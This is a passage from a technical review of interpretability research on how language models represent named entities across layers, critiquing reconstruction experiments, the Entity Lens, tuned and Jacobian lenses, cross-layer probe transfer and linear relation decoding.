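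The gap is large, but names differ from random sequences in several ways. Most random sequences are not units, because they start in the middle of a phrase or even a word. They are also likely to be much rarer than the names. The researchers' results show that frequency is the main factor in reconstruction, so a control that isn't matched for frequency would produce a gap even if models treated entities like any other familiar phrase. The last token of a name is also often enough to predict the rest, as the 33% result from embeddings shows, whereas a final "the" is little help in predicting the two tokens before it.

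The 19% result is more informative, since frequency should matter less when the model can copy. Every sequence had exactly three tokens, so the model only had to find the last one and copy it along with the two before it. Its failure suggests that it relies on some information about where units begin. Part of the difficulty may come from common words that occur several times in a sentence, because the inserted vector would then have to specify which occurrence to copy.

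A fair control would use familiar phrases that don't name anything, matched to the names for frequency, length and how predictable they are from their last token. Feucht and colleagues used token erasure to list the units that Llama-3-8B recognises, and the list includes some candidates, such as "gold medalists", "by per capita income" and "thank you for your understanding". If Phi-2 could reconstruct such phrases about as well as names, the mechanism would apply to familiar units in general.

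Earlier work gives reasons to expect this. Kaplan and colleagues recovered ordinary multi-token words from single vectors in much the same way. Pal and colleagues found that their method predicts upcoming tokens no better when those tokens belong to a multi-token name. Accuracy for names was 44%, 42% and 37% at successive positions, similar to or slightly below the results for text in general. They were predicting what the model would write next, so their result doesn't directly contradict a special mechanism for names the model has already read.

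Morand and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may extend to "other meaningful units". The control supports a difference between meaningful units and arbitrary sequences, but whether entities differ from other meaningful units remains untested.

The abstract also claims that these mechanisms work for "any multi-token entities, including those unseen during training". For unfamiliar names, this is true only when the sentence is available. Without it, reconstruction is poor for the rarest names.

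### Identity and spelling

Exact match measures whether the model reproduces a particular string, so it can miss cases where the model identifies the entity but writes its name differently. Morand and colleagues point out that if the text has "NYC" and the model writes "New York City", their metric counts this as a failure. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how often the vector identifies the entity. They also publish 20 randomly chosen failures of Phi-2 at layer 15, which give some idea of how much the metric underestimates that rate. Ten of them are below.

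| Original name | Phi-2's output | What the output preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | The city, under its current name |
| Major | John Major | Probably the person |
| WARSAW | WAWRZAWA | Something close to "Warszawa", the Polish name |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook | A South Korean footballer |
| Wenchang | Changsha | A Chinese city |
| Alba Berlin | Berlin | The city of a basketball club |
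| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber | The surname |
| John Langmore | John Molyneaux | The first name |
| IGLS | GLIS | The letters |
| Lahd | Hlad | The letters |

"Yangon" for "Rangoon" is the clearest case of a correct identity with the wrong spelling. The names share some letters, but scrambling "Rangoon" would be unlikely to produce the city's other name by chance. The vector must have contained something that identifies the city, from which the model generated the name it was more likely to produce. "WAWRZAWA" may be a similar case, where the model started on the Polish name and misspelt it.

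Two of the 20 failures clearly name the right entity, or three if Warsaw counts. If that share holds for all failures, accepting alternative names would raise the result from about 64% to around 68 or 69%. The sample is small, but it suggests that 64% is a fairly tight lower bound and that most failures are not just spelling differences.

In many of the others, the vector seems to carry a description of the entity that doesn't identify the individual. "Lee Dong-kook" has the right nationality and profession for Kim Pan Keun. For the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjorndalen, Phi-2 wrote "Bjorn Dæhlie", which is almost the name of a Norwegian cross-country skier. Some of this information probably comes from the rest of the sentence, since a vector at the end of a footballer's name can easily include that the text is about football. The model could then have filled in a plausible name.

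"GLIS" and "Hlad" suggest the opposite. They have the right letters in the wrong order, and there is no sign that the model has identified the place or person the text mentions. For obscure names, the vector may contain the pieces of the name out of order.

Exact match can also overstate success. If the model reads "Georgia" and writes "Georgia", the output counts as correct whether the vector represents the country, the American state, or just the word. Unlike a reconstruction test, Sakata's clustering test could distinguish the country from the state.

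The distinction between identity and spelling also reconciles these results with token erasure. If a vector identifies the Eiffel Tower, the model can generate the name from memory even when a probe no longer finds "Eif" and "fel" in the vector. The model could do much the same after reading "the most famous landmark in Paris is the".

If this account is right, reconstruction should depend heavily on how well the model has learned the name, and it does. Rare names should also show less erasure, because the model has no stored name and can only keep the pieces. Feucht and colleagues studied only entities that the models had learned, so their results don't show what happens with people who aren't famous or with invented towns. A good way to check this would be to test both erasure and reconstruction on the same names in the same model.

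### Averaged and cleaned vectors

Morand and colleagues also asked whether some other vector would work better than the one at the last token. They first tried the average of the hidden states at all of a name's tokens. If the name runs from position $a$ to position $b$,

$$\bar{z}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{i=a}^{b} z_i^{\ell}.$$

In Phi-2, this improved reconstruction both with and without the sentence. At the embedding layer, exact match without the sentence rose from 33% to 51%. An average of embeddings has no information about order, so the model has to arrange the pieces of the name itself, and it sometimes gets the order wrong. From the averaged embeddings of "ITALY" it wrote "YALIT", which is what you get by splitting the name into "IT", "AL" and "Y" and reversing the pieces. Unlike "Yangon", this error doesn't show whether the model recognised the entity.

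At middle layers, the last-token vector reaches 64%, compared with the 51% baseline, so it must contain more than an unordered mixture of the name's tokens. Morand and colleagues suggest that the extra information may include the tokens' relative positions. It may also be the entity's identity, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two.

Averaging probably helps because erasure affects only the last token of a name. The vectors at the earlier tokens still encode those tokens, and the average includes that information. But averaging requires knowing where the name begins and ends, which the researchers get from labels in the data. Although averaging improves reconstruction, it is a worse test of the hypothesis that a single vector represents the entity.

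Their linear map $Wz + b$, meant to "clean" contextual noise out of each vector before insertion, also improved reconstruction in both settings. They plot the gain but don't state its size. They suggest the map may also strengthen the features that matter for names.

The map has far more capacity than the task vector. In Phi-2, $W$ has $2{,}560 \times 2{,}560$ entries and $b$ has 2,560, for a total of about 6.56 million parameters, 2,561 times as many as the task vector. The map's output also depends on $z$, so the map could learn to send the vectors of particular training names to inputs that make the model write those names.

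The map can memorise only a limited amount this way. Each coordinate of its output depends on 2,561 adjustable numbers, so in general it can match arbitrary targets exactly for at most 2,561 different input vectors. The training set has 7,820 names, and most of the common ones appear in several sentences. But an approximate match may be enough for the model to write the name. The map could therefore learn to handle the few hundred most common names very well, and if those names also appear in the test set, the score would rise without any general improvement in the vectors.

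The map might instead convert hidden states into the format of embeddings, as Kaplan's layer-specific maps did. If that explains the gain, it is some evidence against a single format shared by all layers.

Some simple tests would help distinguish these explanations. If the gain is as large for names absent from the training set, memorisation can't be the reason. If the map removes context, the cleaned vectors for one name in two different sentences should be more similar than the originals. An embedding contains no context to remove, so any gain at the embedding layer must have another cause. Morand and colleagues report none of these tests, but they find that cleaned and averaged vectors are worse for decoding facts such as a landmark's country, which suggests that some of what they remove is information about the entity.

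### The Entity Lens

Nothing restricts the procedure to the last tokens of names. The Entity Lens applies it to every token of a text at every layer and displays the results as a grid. The main illustration uses Phi-2, without context, on the fragment "The City of Lights iconic landmark". For the last three words, the lens produces the following:

| Layer | " Lights" | " iconic" | " landmark" |
|---|---|---|---|
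| 6 | City of Lights | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 11 | Paris, the City of Light | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 21 | City of Lights | iconic | landmark |
| 26 | Paris | Paris | landmark |
| 32 | Paris | Eiffel Tower's iconic | Eiffel Tower |

In the column for " Lights", one vector is enough by layer 6 to produce the whole phrase "City of Lights". The plain logit lens shows only "metaphor" at that layer. At layer 11 the output also names Paris, the city the nickname refers to, although the word isn't in the text.

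Morand and colleagues read the last column in the same way, saying that the model retrieves a representation associated with the Eiffel Tower while processing "landmark". But "Eiffel Tower" appears there only at layer 32, the last layer, where the model uses the vector to predict the next token. "Eiffel Tower" is a natural continuation of the fragment, so the lens may be showing what the model is about to write rather than what it takes "landmark" to refer to. At the previous word, " iconic", the logit lens's top prediction at layer 32 is "E", which supports this reading.

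Pal and colleagues built their own lens to show this kind of forecast. For the text "Marty McFly from", it produces "Back to the Future" from the last token's vector at layer 25 of GPT-J. Late-layer outputs of the Entity Lens are ambiguous unless we can distinguish a forecast from a representation of what the model has read.

The lens also can't indicate that a vector doesn't represent an entity. Its task vectors were trained only on names, and it tends to produce a name anyway. For example, it produces "the United States of America" from the embedding of " of".

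In a second illustration, the model is given the sentence "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells". At " latter", the lens outputs "Mandelbrot", which Morand and colleagues take as a sign that the model links the phrase to the right person. However, the lens also outputs "Mandelbrot" from the embedding of " latter", which contains no information about the sentence, and from the embeddings of " meet", the comma, " the" and " tells". In this sentence, "Mandelbrot" seems to be the default answer when the inserted vector doesn't provide enough information for another. The outputs at some higher layers depend more on the token, with "Meeting" for " meet" and "Mandelbrot" for " latter", but a sentence in which "the latter" refers to someone other than the default would be a much better test.

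The researchers describe the lens as a preliminary demonstration and do not measure how often it identifies entities that the text doesn't name. The lens also returns only one name per vector, whereas the logit lens ranks many candidates. They suggest that searching over several candidate outputs could remove this limit.

### Starting from a description

In all of Morand's reconstruction experiments, the model has read the name before it has to write it. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) instead gave three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini) descriptions of 200 objects, followed by "This object is called", and examined the hidden state at "called". Apart from one dictionary definition, the descriptions never contained the name, so the hidden state couldn't simply retain the tokens of a name the model had read. The names are common nouns rather than names of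 particular entities, which limits the comparison with Morand's experiments.

He tested the same states in several ways. The first test compares the state after the description with the state the model forms when it reads the name. The correct name is ranked against ten others about equally familiar to the model, and the score is one divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. Guessing would score 0.27 on average. At each model's best layer, the scores were between 0.73 and 0.91.

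He then inserted the state into a separate written prompt, as Patchscopes does, and checked whether the model would produce the name. This method's best scores on the same scale were only 0.29 to 0.35. The logit lens also scored close to chance halfway through each model, and scored 0.39 to 0.62 three quarters of the way through.

Activation patching had little effect halfway through the models when only the vector at "called" was copied into a prompt with no real description. It raised the log-probability of the name by at most 0.15 compared with vectors from unrelated descriptions, which multiplies the probability by about 1.16, and gave no gain compared with the description of a closely related object. At three quarters of the depth, the advantage over unrelated descriptions was at least 4.58, or a roughly hundredfold increase in probability. Copying the vectors at all of the description's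 tokens had a large effect at both depths, but as Cárdenas Piepereit notes, this comes close to giving the model the description itself.

Similarity easily recovers the name from the later middle layers, but the written prompt rarely recovers it from any layer. This may be a limitation of the prompt, which was not trained for the task. Pal's experiments show that a learned prompt can work much better than written ones. Running Morand's learned task vectors on these states would be an obvious next step.

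Another possibility, which some of the data fit, is that a state can resemble the state for a name without being able to produce the name. Cárdenas Piepereit compared objects that a model could match to the right description but failed to name with similar objects that it named correctly. The similarity scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, but patching in the description's vectors raised the probability of the correct name less for the objects the model had failed to name.

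This evidence warrants some caution because the comparison used 15 to 34 pairs of objects per model, and the largest model ran at reduced numerical precision. AI agents wrote the descriptions and code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and the same AI model simulated its internal review. The analysis plan was fixed in advance but not publicly registered.

Morand's best models fail to write out about 35% of names. If the pattern holds up, some of the vectors for those names may still identify the right entity, and reconstruction would then underestimate how often a model forms an entity representation.

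## Whether a vector from one layer works at another

In a hypothetical model whose hidden states contain only two numbers, the vector for Paris at one layer might be (1, 0) and the vector for Rome (0, 1). If the next layer rotates every vector 90 degrees anticlockwise, Paris moves to (0, 1) and Rome to (−1, 0).

At the earlier layer, a probe can output "Paris" when the left number is larger than the right one and "Rome" when it is smaller. At the later layer, a new probe can output "Rome" when the left number is below −0.5 and "Paris" otherwise. If we apply the earlier layer's probe to the later layer, it outputs "Rome" for both cities, because Paris is now at (0, 1), where the left number is smaller. It gets half the cities right, which is no better than guessing.

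Moving vectors between layers also fails. The later layer's vector for Paris is the same as the earlier layer's vector for Rome. If we insert it at the earlier layer, the next layer turns it into (−1, 0), and the model continues as if the text had named Rome. In this toy model, entities are readable at every layer, but no single reader works at both layers, and a vector from one layer can't be used at the other.

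The distance and angle between the two cities' vectors are still the same at both layers. A method that measures only how vectors within a layer relate to each other would show no difference between the two layers.

### Morand's evidence

Morand and colleagues base their claim mainly on the reconstruction experiment, where the model can use vectors from every layer even though they all enter at the input.

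This experiment varies the layer a vector comes from but not the layer it goes to, so it can't show, for example, whether layer 20 could use a vector from layer 6. The reader is the same model throughout, except for a small part, a task vector that differs for each source layer. This makes the test stricter than one that allows a new reader for each layer, but less strict than one that requires a single reader for all layers.

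In an appendix, Morand and colleagues replace the separate task vectors with the one they trained on layer 20 of Phi-2, using it at every displayed layer of their "City of Lights" example. The outputs still make sense, and the researchers take this as support for layer-agnostic representations.

One fragment is very little evidence for a general claim. The researchers give no exact match rates for task vectors used outside their own layers, although they had the trained vectors and the test set. The outputs also agree almost cell for cell with those of the layer-specific task vectors. This is surprising because the researchers describe the task vectors as not particularly similar, so the comparison needs to be repeated on other sentences before anyone relies on it.

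The task vectors could differ between layers even if the layers use the same code. Many different task vectors may work equally well for one layer, and the one that training finds could depend on where it starts. Training several task vectors for one layer from different starting points would show how much of the difference comes from the layer itself.

Morand and colleagues mention that a single general task vector would be more practical, but leave it for future work. It would also be a much better test of layer-agnosticism than the layer-20 example. Layer-agnosticism remains an assumption until a single vector is shown to do nearly as well at every layer as the specialised vectors.

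### What an extra input vector can do

Success at the input is still informative, because a task vector can't undo an arbitrary change of format. Suppose Phi-2 stored entities at layer 20 in a rotated version of the format its first layers use. Specifying a rotation in 2,560 dimensions takes 2,560 × 2,559 / 2 numbers, or about 3.3 million, and the task vector has only 2,560.

The two-dimensional example illustrates the problem. Suppose we try to repair the earlier layer's reader by adding a fixed vector $(t_1, t_2)$ to everything from the later layer. The reader subtracts the right number from the left one, and the result is the same for Paris (on the left of the equation) and Rome (in the middle):

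$$(0 + t_1) - (1 + t_2) = (-1 + t_1) - (0 + t_2) = t_1 - t_2 - 1.$$

Whatever we add, the reader gives both cities the same answer.

A task vector can do somewhat more than this, because it is a separate input and the model's layers are nonlinear. It could, in principle, trigger a circuit that translates layer 20's code into the code of the first layers. But the model would already need to have such a circuit, and training seems unlikely to produce one because vectors never pass from later layers to earlier ones in normal use.

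The residual stream provides a simpler explanation. If we insert the vector $z^{20}$ at the input, the vector at that position after layer 20 of the new run is

$$\tilde{z}^{20} = z^{20} + \sum_{k=1}^{20} \left(\tilde{a}^{k} + \tilde{m}^{k}\right),$$

where $\tilde{a}^{k}$ and $\tilde{m}^{k}$ are the attention and MLP updates in the new run. Hidden states usually grow longer through the layers, so $z^{20}$ is likely to be much longer than an ordinary embedding. The early updates don't grow in proportion, because normalisation rescales each layer's input before attention and the MLP process it. The sum may therefore be small compared with $z^{20}$, and layer 21 would receive roughly the vector it normally receives.

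In that case, the early layers would only carry the entity vector to the layers that can use it. The model could then pass the reconstruction test even if its early and late layers encoded entities in entirely different ways. To check this, researchers could zero the first 20 layers' updates at the position where the vector is inserted and stop other positions from attending to it in those layers. If the model still wrote out the names just as well, the early layers would have contributed nothing to reading the names from the vector.

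A less extreme possibility is that the early layers can use part of the vector, since the residual stream normally preserves what they wrote. We should therefore expect some success from almost any transformer, so it is weak evidence for a layer-agnostic representation if vectors from every layer produce some names. The drop in performance when a vector moves to another layer is more informative.

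### Inserting vectors into written prompts

Training can adapt a task vector to one layer's format, but it can't adapt a fixed prompt written in ordinary words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the technique Kaplan used, treats the source and target layers as separate choices. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) replaces a placeholder in a question with a hidden state, which the model then describes.

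When a vector is reinserted at the layer it came from, as in Pal's experiments, the later layers receive it in their usual format. Success then shows that the vector contains the information, but not that two layers share a code. Inserting the vector at a different layer does test for a shared code, although the test may succeed just because early layers pass the vector along.

Open-ended descriptions are difficult to score, which is one reason Morand and colleagues ask for names instead. Kaplan's experiment with assembled words has a clear score, which fell for vectors from later layers. Their format may be less like the input format. They may also contain less about the word and more about what comes next.

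In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one within the same prompt and runs the model on from there. They studied two-step questions, such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model must identify John Lennon before it can retrieve the name of his wife, Yoko Ono. If it identifies him only at a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could retrieve facts about him. Back-patching runs those layers again after the model has identified him.

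In up to 66% of the cases a model had got wrong, at least one back-patch, which copies a later layer's vector into an earlier layer, led to the correct answer. This is better evidence of a shared code than reconstruction at the input. The later layers already had that vector in the original run and the answer was still wrong, so merely carrying it upwards would not help. If the improvement is genuine, the earlier layers must be able to use a later layer's vector.

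However, the 66% figure includes every question that at least one back-patch corrected. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later source layer and an earlier target layer, so a full search gives each wrong answer many chances to become right by accident. Choosing one pair of layers using some questions and measuring its success rate on others would be more informative. Back-patching a vector from an unrelated question would show how often a disturbance alone changes a wrong answer to the right one.

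### How the code drifts

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known evidence that formats change between layers. It applies a separate correction, $A_\ell z^\ell + b_\ell$, at each layer and predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does. These corrections would not help if every layer already used the output format. Belrose and colleagues also found that a correction from one layer works fairly well at nearby layers, so the change seems to be gradual.

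But the tuned lens can improve predictions without translating vectors better. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ was close to the identity, so it left the vector almost unchanged. Nearly all the improvement came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. Adding the same vector every time can make common next tokens more likely, but it can't translate the vector for Paris differently from the vector for Rome. The tuned lens's advantage at these layers is therefore poor evidence of a rotated code.

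Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, tested translation between layers more directly. They fitted linear maps from the hidden states at one layer to those at another, which amounts to choosing the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\sum \left\lVert A z^{\ell} - z^{\ell'} \right\rVert^2.$$

In GPT-2 and BERT, these maps approximated later layers' representations and predictions better than using the earlier vectors unchanged. The toy model would give the same result, because a matrix that rotates vectors by 90 degrees translates perfectly between its two layers. A good linear map is therefore evidence that information survives and that its format changes, but not that the later layers could use the untranslated vector.

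Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z \approx b + \sum_k f_k(z)\, d_k,$$

where most of the strengths $f_k(z)$ are zero. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one dictionary on all layers of a model at once. They expected a direction to switch on at some layer and stay active afterwards, since the residual stream preserves information.

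For a given token, individual directions were often active at only one layer, but the same direction could be active at different layers for different tokens. In larger models, directions were active over more layers. The pattern was similar after Lawson and colleagues applied tuned-lens corrections, which suggests that a simple linear change of format between layers isn't the main explanation.

This result fits poorly with a representation that forms once and stays fixed, but it doesn't rule out a persistent entity vector. The dictionary covers everything in the hidden state, including grammar and predictions about the next token, and these may change while the entity's identity stays the same. A sparse autoencoder can also describe one persistent property with different directions at different layers. A more relevant test would track, across layers, only the directions that distinguish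 one entity from another.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a way of finding each layer's format from the model's own computation, without training a translator. They consider a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and calculate how it would change the final hidden state at that position and at later ones. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

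$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial z_t^{\ell}}\right].$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual output steps:

$$\text{lens}(z^\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell z^\ell)\right).$$

The result is a list of tokens that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

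A prompt that requires the model to work out the colour of Mars shows the difference between the two lenses. The Jacobian lens produces "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also produces "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it produces only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The information seems to be present in those lower layers in a format that the output matrix can't decode.

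The researchers number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it shows concepts that often persist from one token to the next. After that, it mainly shows the next token. The researchers based these boundaries on several measures, including how concentrated the scores are on a few tokens and how often the top-scoring token stays the same as the text continues.

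The Jacobian lens can read content across roughly the middle half of the model's layers. It uses a different matrix at each layer, so this is evidence that concepts are readable at every layer in that range, but not that the same matrix would work at all of them.

The matrices change considerably across layers. For each token, the lens defines a direction at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues compared these directions with the logit lens's fixed ones. The average cosine between them was close to 0 before layer 38 and rose to about 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees) over the next 20 or so layers. The two sets nearly coincide only in the last few layers.

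The layer-specific directions also have a larger effect on the model's output. Removing the direction for an intermediate step, such as "Mars", changed the output about twice as much with the Jacobian lens's directions as with those of the logit lens or the tuned lens. This suggests that the change in direction across layers reflects the model's computation and is not just an artifact of the lens.

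### Where the middle layers agree

One of Gurnee's comparisons grouped the middle layers together, though this doesn't necessarily mean that they share a code. The researchers arranged the lens's directions for all tokens as the rows of a matrix $V_\ell$ and calculated the similarity of every pair of rows. They then used centered kernel alignment to measure how closely the pattern of similarities at one layer matched that at another. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle section and a short final one.

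But this method can't detect a rotation that all the directions share. If $R$ is a rotation and $V_{\ell'} = V_\ell R$, then

$$V_{\ell'} V_{\ell'}^{\top} = V_\ell R R^{\top} V_\ell^{\top} = V_\ell V_\ell^{\top}.$$

The toy model's two layers would count as identical, even though a reader from one fails at the other. The middle block does show that its layers arrange concepts similarly relative to one another. For example, Paris may be closer to Rome than to a banana at all of these layers, even though the directions of all three vectors change from layer to layer.

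Comparing each layer's directions with the output directions doesn't show whether a vector from one layer works at another, because two directions can both be 45 degrees from a third and still be perpendicular to each other. We would need the cosine between the directions for the same token at two middle layers or, better, the accuracy of one layer's reader when applied to the other layer.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the layers before layer 38 may contain no concepts in a form the model could put into words, or that the lens may fail to find them. The lens might miss them because it relies on average linear effects on the final layer, which could be a poor guide when most of the model's nonlinear processing is still to come.

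To look for a change without relying on the lens, they gave the model mixtures of two country names. They replaced a country's embedding with $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$ in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting hidden state had moved from the one for country $B$ to the one for country $A$:

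$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\left(z(\alpha) - z_B\right) \cdot \left(z_A - z_B\right)}{\left\lVert z_A - z_B \right\rVert^2}.$$

Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the early layers largely preserved the mixture, so $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From around layer 38, the hidden state was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The way the model represents countries seems to change at that depth.

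The early layers can still contain entity information. When the embedding clearly named one country, the Jacobian lens began to detect it after only a few layers. Kaplan's results also suggest that, at least in Llama-2-7B, a vector can identify a word well before a third of the way through the model. The early vectors may identify the country but need further processing to resolve an ambiguous input.

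The lens gives limited evidence about entities in general. Like the logit lens, it scores only single tokens, though Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer phrases. It also missed most of the variance in vectors they built for various concepts from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]". The sparse part that the lens describes accounted for a median of 6 to 7%, and the rest could follow a different pattern across layers.

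*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Jacobian lens to entities by averaging Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "[entity] is known for". The resulting "entity lens" is unrelated to Morand's Entity Lens and shows what the model associates with an entity, not the entity's full name. It uses one layer, fixed in advance, so it provides no evidence about transfer between layers.

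### A transfer matrix for entities

The most direct way to check whether one reader works throughout a model is to train one at each layer and test it at all the others. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) did this in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, with an eight-layer transformer they trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. Morand and colleagues report no comparable test for entities.

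Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 linear probes at each layer, each predicting whether one of the nine digits is already present in one of the puzzle's 27 rows, columns and boxes. The probes read hidden states from the token that marks the end of the starting clues, with 5,120 puzzles used for training and another 1,280 for testing. They then applied each layer's probes to all the other layers without retraining.

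Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer. Those from any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at the other three, so the model keeps the same linear code for these facts over those four layers. The model also uses this code to make predictions, since its top prediction changed in 99% of cases when the researchers altered the directions for a digit's row, column and box so that the digit appeared to be there already.

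The early probes' failure at later layers is harder to interpret, because Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the full set of facts is absent before layer 4. If so, those probes had little to learn, and their failure doesn't show that the encoding rotated. To show that the encoding changed, we need two layers where probes succeed on the layer they were trained on, but a probe trained on one fails on the other.

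Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of a reader that we train at layer $i$ and test at layer $j$, and let $C_j$ be the accuracy of a control at layer $j$, such as a reader trained on shuffled labels. A useful measure of transfer is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - C_j}{A_{jj} - C_j}.$$

A value of 1 means the transferred reader does as well as one trained at layer $j$, and 0 means it does no better than the control. In the toy model, the earlier layer's reader scores 0 at the later layer. The measure is meaningful only where the reader trained at layer $j$ clearly beats the control.

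Dividing by the local reader's success matters because some layers have better representations than others. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers gave stronger features than final layers on 32 text-embedding tasks. If a layer-12 reader does worse at layer 30, the format may have changed, or layer 30 may have less useful information for any reader to recover.

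The Sudoku study also shows that a probe's accuracy can fall sharply even when its direction is still right. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes to later steps of a solution, accuracy fell towards zero, but the middle-layer probes still ranked cases almost perfectly (AUROC 1.0). The cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong because far more digits are present near the end of a puzzle.

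The same problem could arise between layers. If every vector at a new layer includes an extra constant $c$, a probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (z + c) + b = w \cdot z + b + w \cdot c.$$

A constant offset between two layers shifts all of a probe's scores equally, so the probe can fail even though the entities keep the same positions relative to one another. When a probe chooses among many entities, the offset can also make it give the same default answer for every input. Researchers should therefore test transfer both with the original vectors and after subtracting each layer's average vector. If transfer succeeds only after the subtraction, the layers encode entities the same way apart from a constant offset.

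A reader trained on entities could appear to recognise the Eiffel Tower at every layer just by detecting the token " Tower". The test set should therefore include names that end in the same token, such as "Eiffel Tower" and "Tokyo Tower", and use sentences not seen in training. Including several names for the same entity would help distinguish a code for the entity from a code for its spelling.

The resulting matrix could take several forms:

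| Pattern | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| High values throughout, from the layer where the entity becomes readable | One code for the rest of the model |
| High values within a block of layers and low values outside it | A shared code within that block |
| High values near the diagonal that fade with distance | Gradual drift |
| High values only on the diagonal | A different code at each layer |

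Evidence from the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens suggests that gradual drift or a block of middle layers is most likely. A matrix with high values throughout would support the hypothesis much more strongly than anything Morand and colleagues report. Either of the last two patterns would refute the claim that one linear reader works at all layers, although the model might still be able to use the vectors.

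If transfer fails, another test could show whether the code has merely rotated between layers. Researchers could find the rotation $Q$ that best maps the vectors at layer $j$ onto those at layer $i$, then apply layer $i$'s reader to the rotated vectors. In the toy model, this would restore perfect accuracy. Researchers would have to fit $Q$ on some entities and test it on others, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can closely match a small set of vectors even if the code has changed in other ways.

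A first test that takes less compute could use the task vectors Morand has already trained. Phi-2 has 33 sets of vectors, counting the embeddings, and a task vector for each. Testing every task vector on every set would mean 1,089 combinations but no new training. Using only every fourth layer would reduce this to 81 combinations, or about 900,000 short generations on the full test set. This would replace the single displayed fragment with exact match rates for thousands of names.

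In that matrix, every vector would still enter at the input. To test whether vectors work across layers more generally, researchers would also need to vary the target layer and compare each result with inserting the vector at its original layer. They should keep the prompt the same and include vectors from unrelated entities as a control. They would need to treat some failures separately, because inserting a vector after the model has stopped using that position would have little effect even if all layers encoded entities in the same way.

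## Attributes and relations in an entity's vector

A language model can complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and its hidden state at " Davis" already contains much of the information it needs. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked how simple a calculation could produce the answer from that vector. Morand and colleagues later adapted their method to test whether entity representations can be manipulated.

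### Linear relation decoding

Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, taken from an early or middle layer. Let $o$ be the final-layer hidden state from which the model picks the first token of its answer. For a fixed relation, such as "plays the instrument", everything the model does in between is some function $o = F(s)$. This function covers many layers of attention and MLPs, so it could be very complicated. Hernandez and colleagues propose that for many relations it is close to

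$$o \approx \beta W s + b,$$

with the same $W$ and $b$ for every subject.

They get $W$ from the model itself. For each of eight example subjects $s_i$, they compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$, and then they average:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right).$$

Eight examples are enough because each one provides a whole matrix. Ordinary linear regression gets only one input-output pair from each example, and it did worse with the same eight.

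The constant $\beta$ corrects for $W$'s tendency to underestimate how much the output changes between subjects. In four relations the researchers checked, moving from one subject's vector to another's changed the output 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as $W$ predicted. The model's function is therefore flatter near each subject than between subjects. This resembles the abrupt switch between countries that Gurnee and colleagues saw when they mixed two names. Setting $\beta$ to 2.25 for GPT-J raised the linear map's average accuracy from 43% to 59%. A linear map with a steeper slope therefore describes the differences between subjects fairly well, although the function is not really linear.

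TransE's rule, which adds a relation vector to the subject, is the special case where $\beta W$ is the identity matrix. Hernandez and colleagues also tested this case, and it matched the model much less often.

### Which relations fit

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and the researchers used only facts that the model gets right. They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map's top token matches the model's own. Causality is how often an edit based on the map makes the model give a chosen different answer. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, they take the output state $o'$ of a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and add

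$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to the vector at " Davis". $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that leaves out the directions to which $W$ barely responds.

These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Distinct answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 56% | 91% |
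| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
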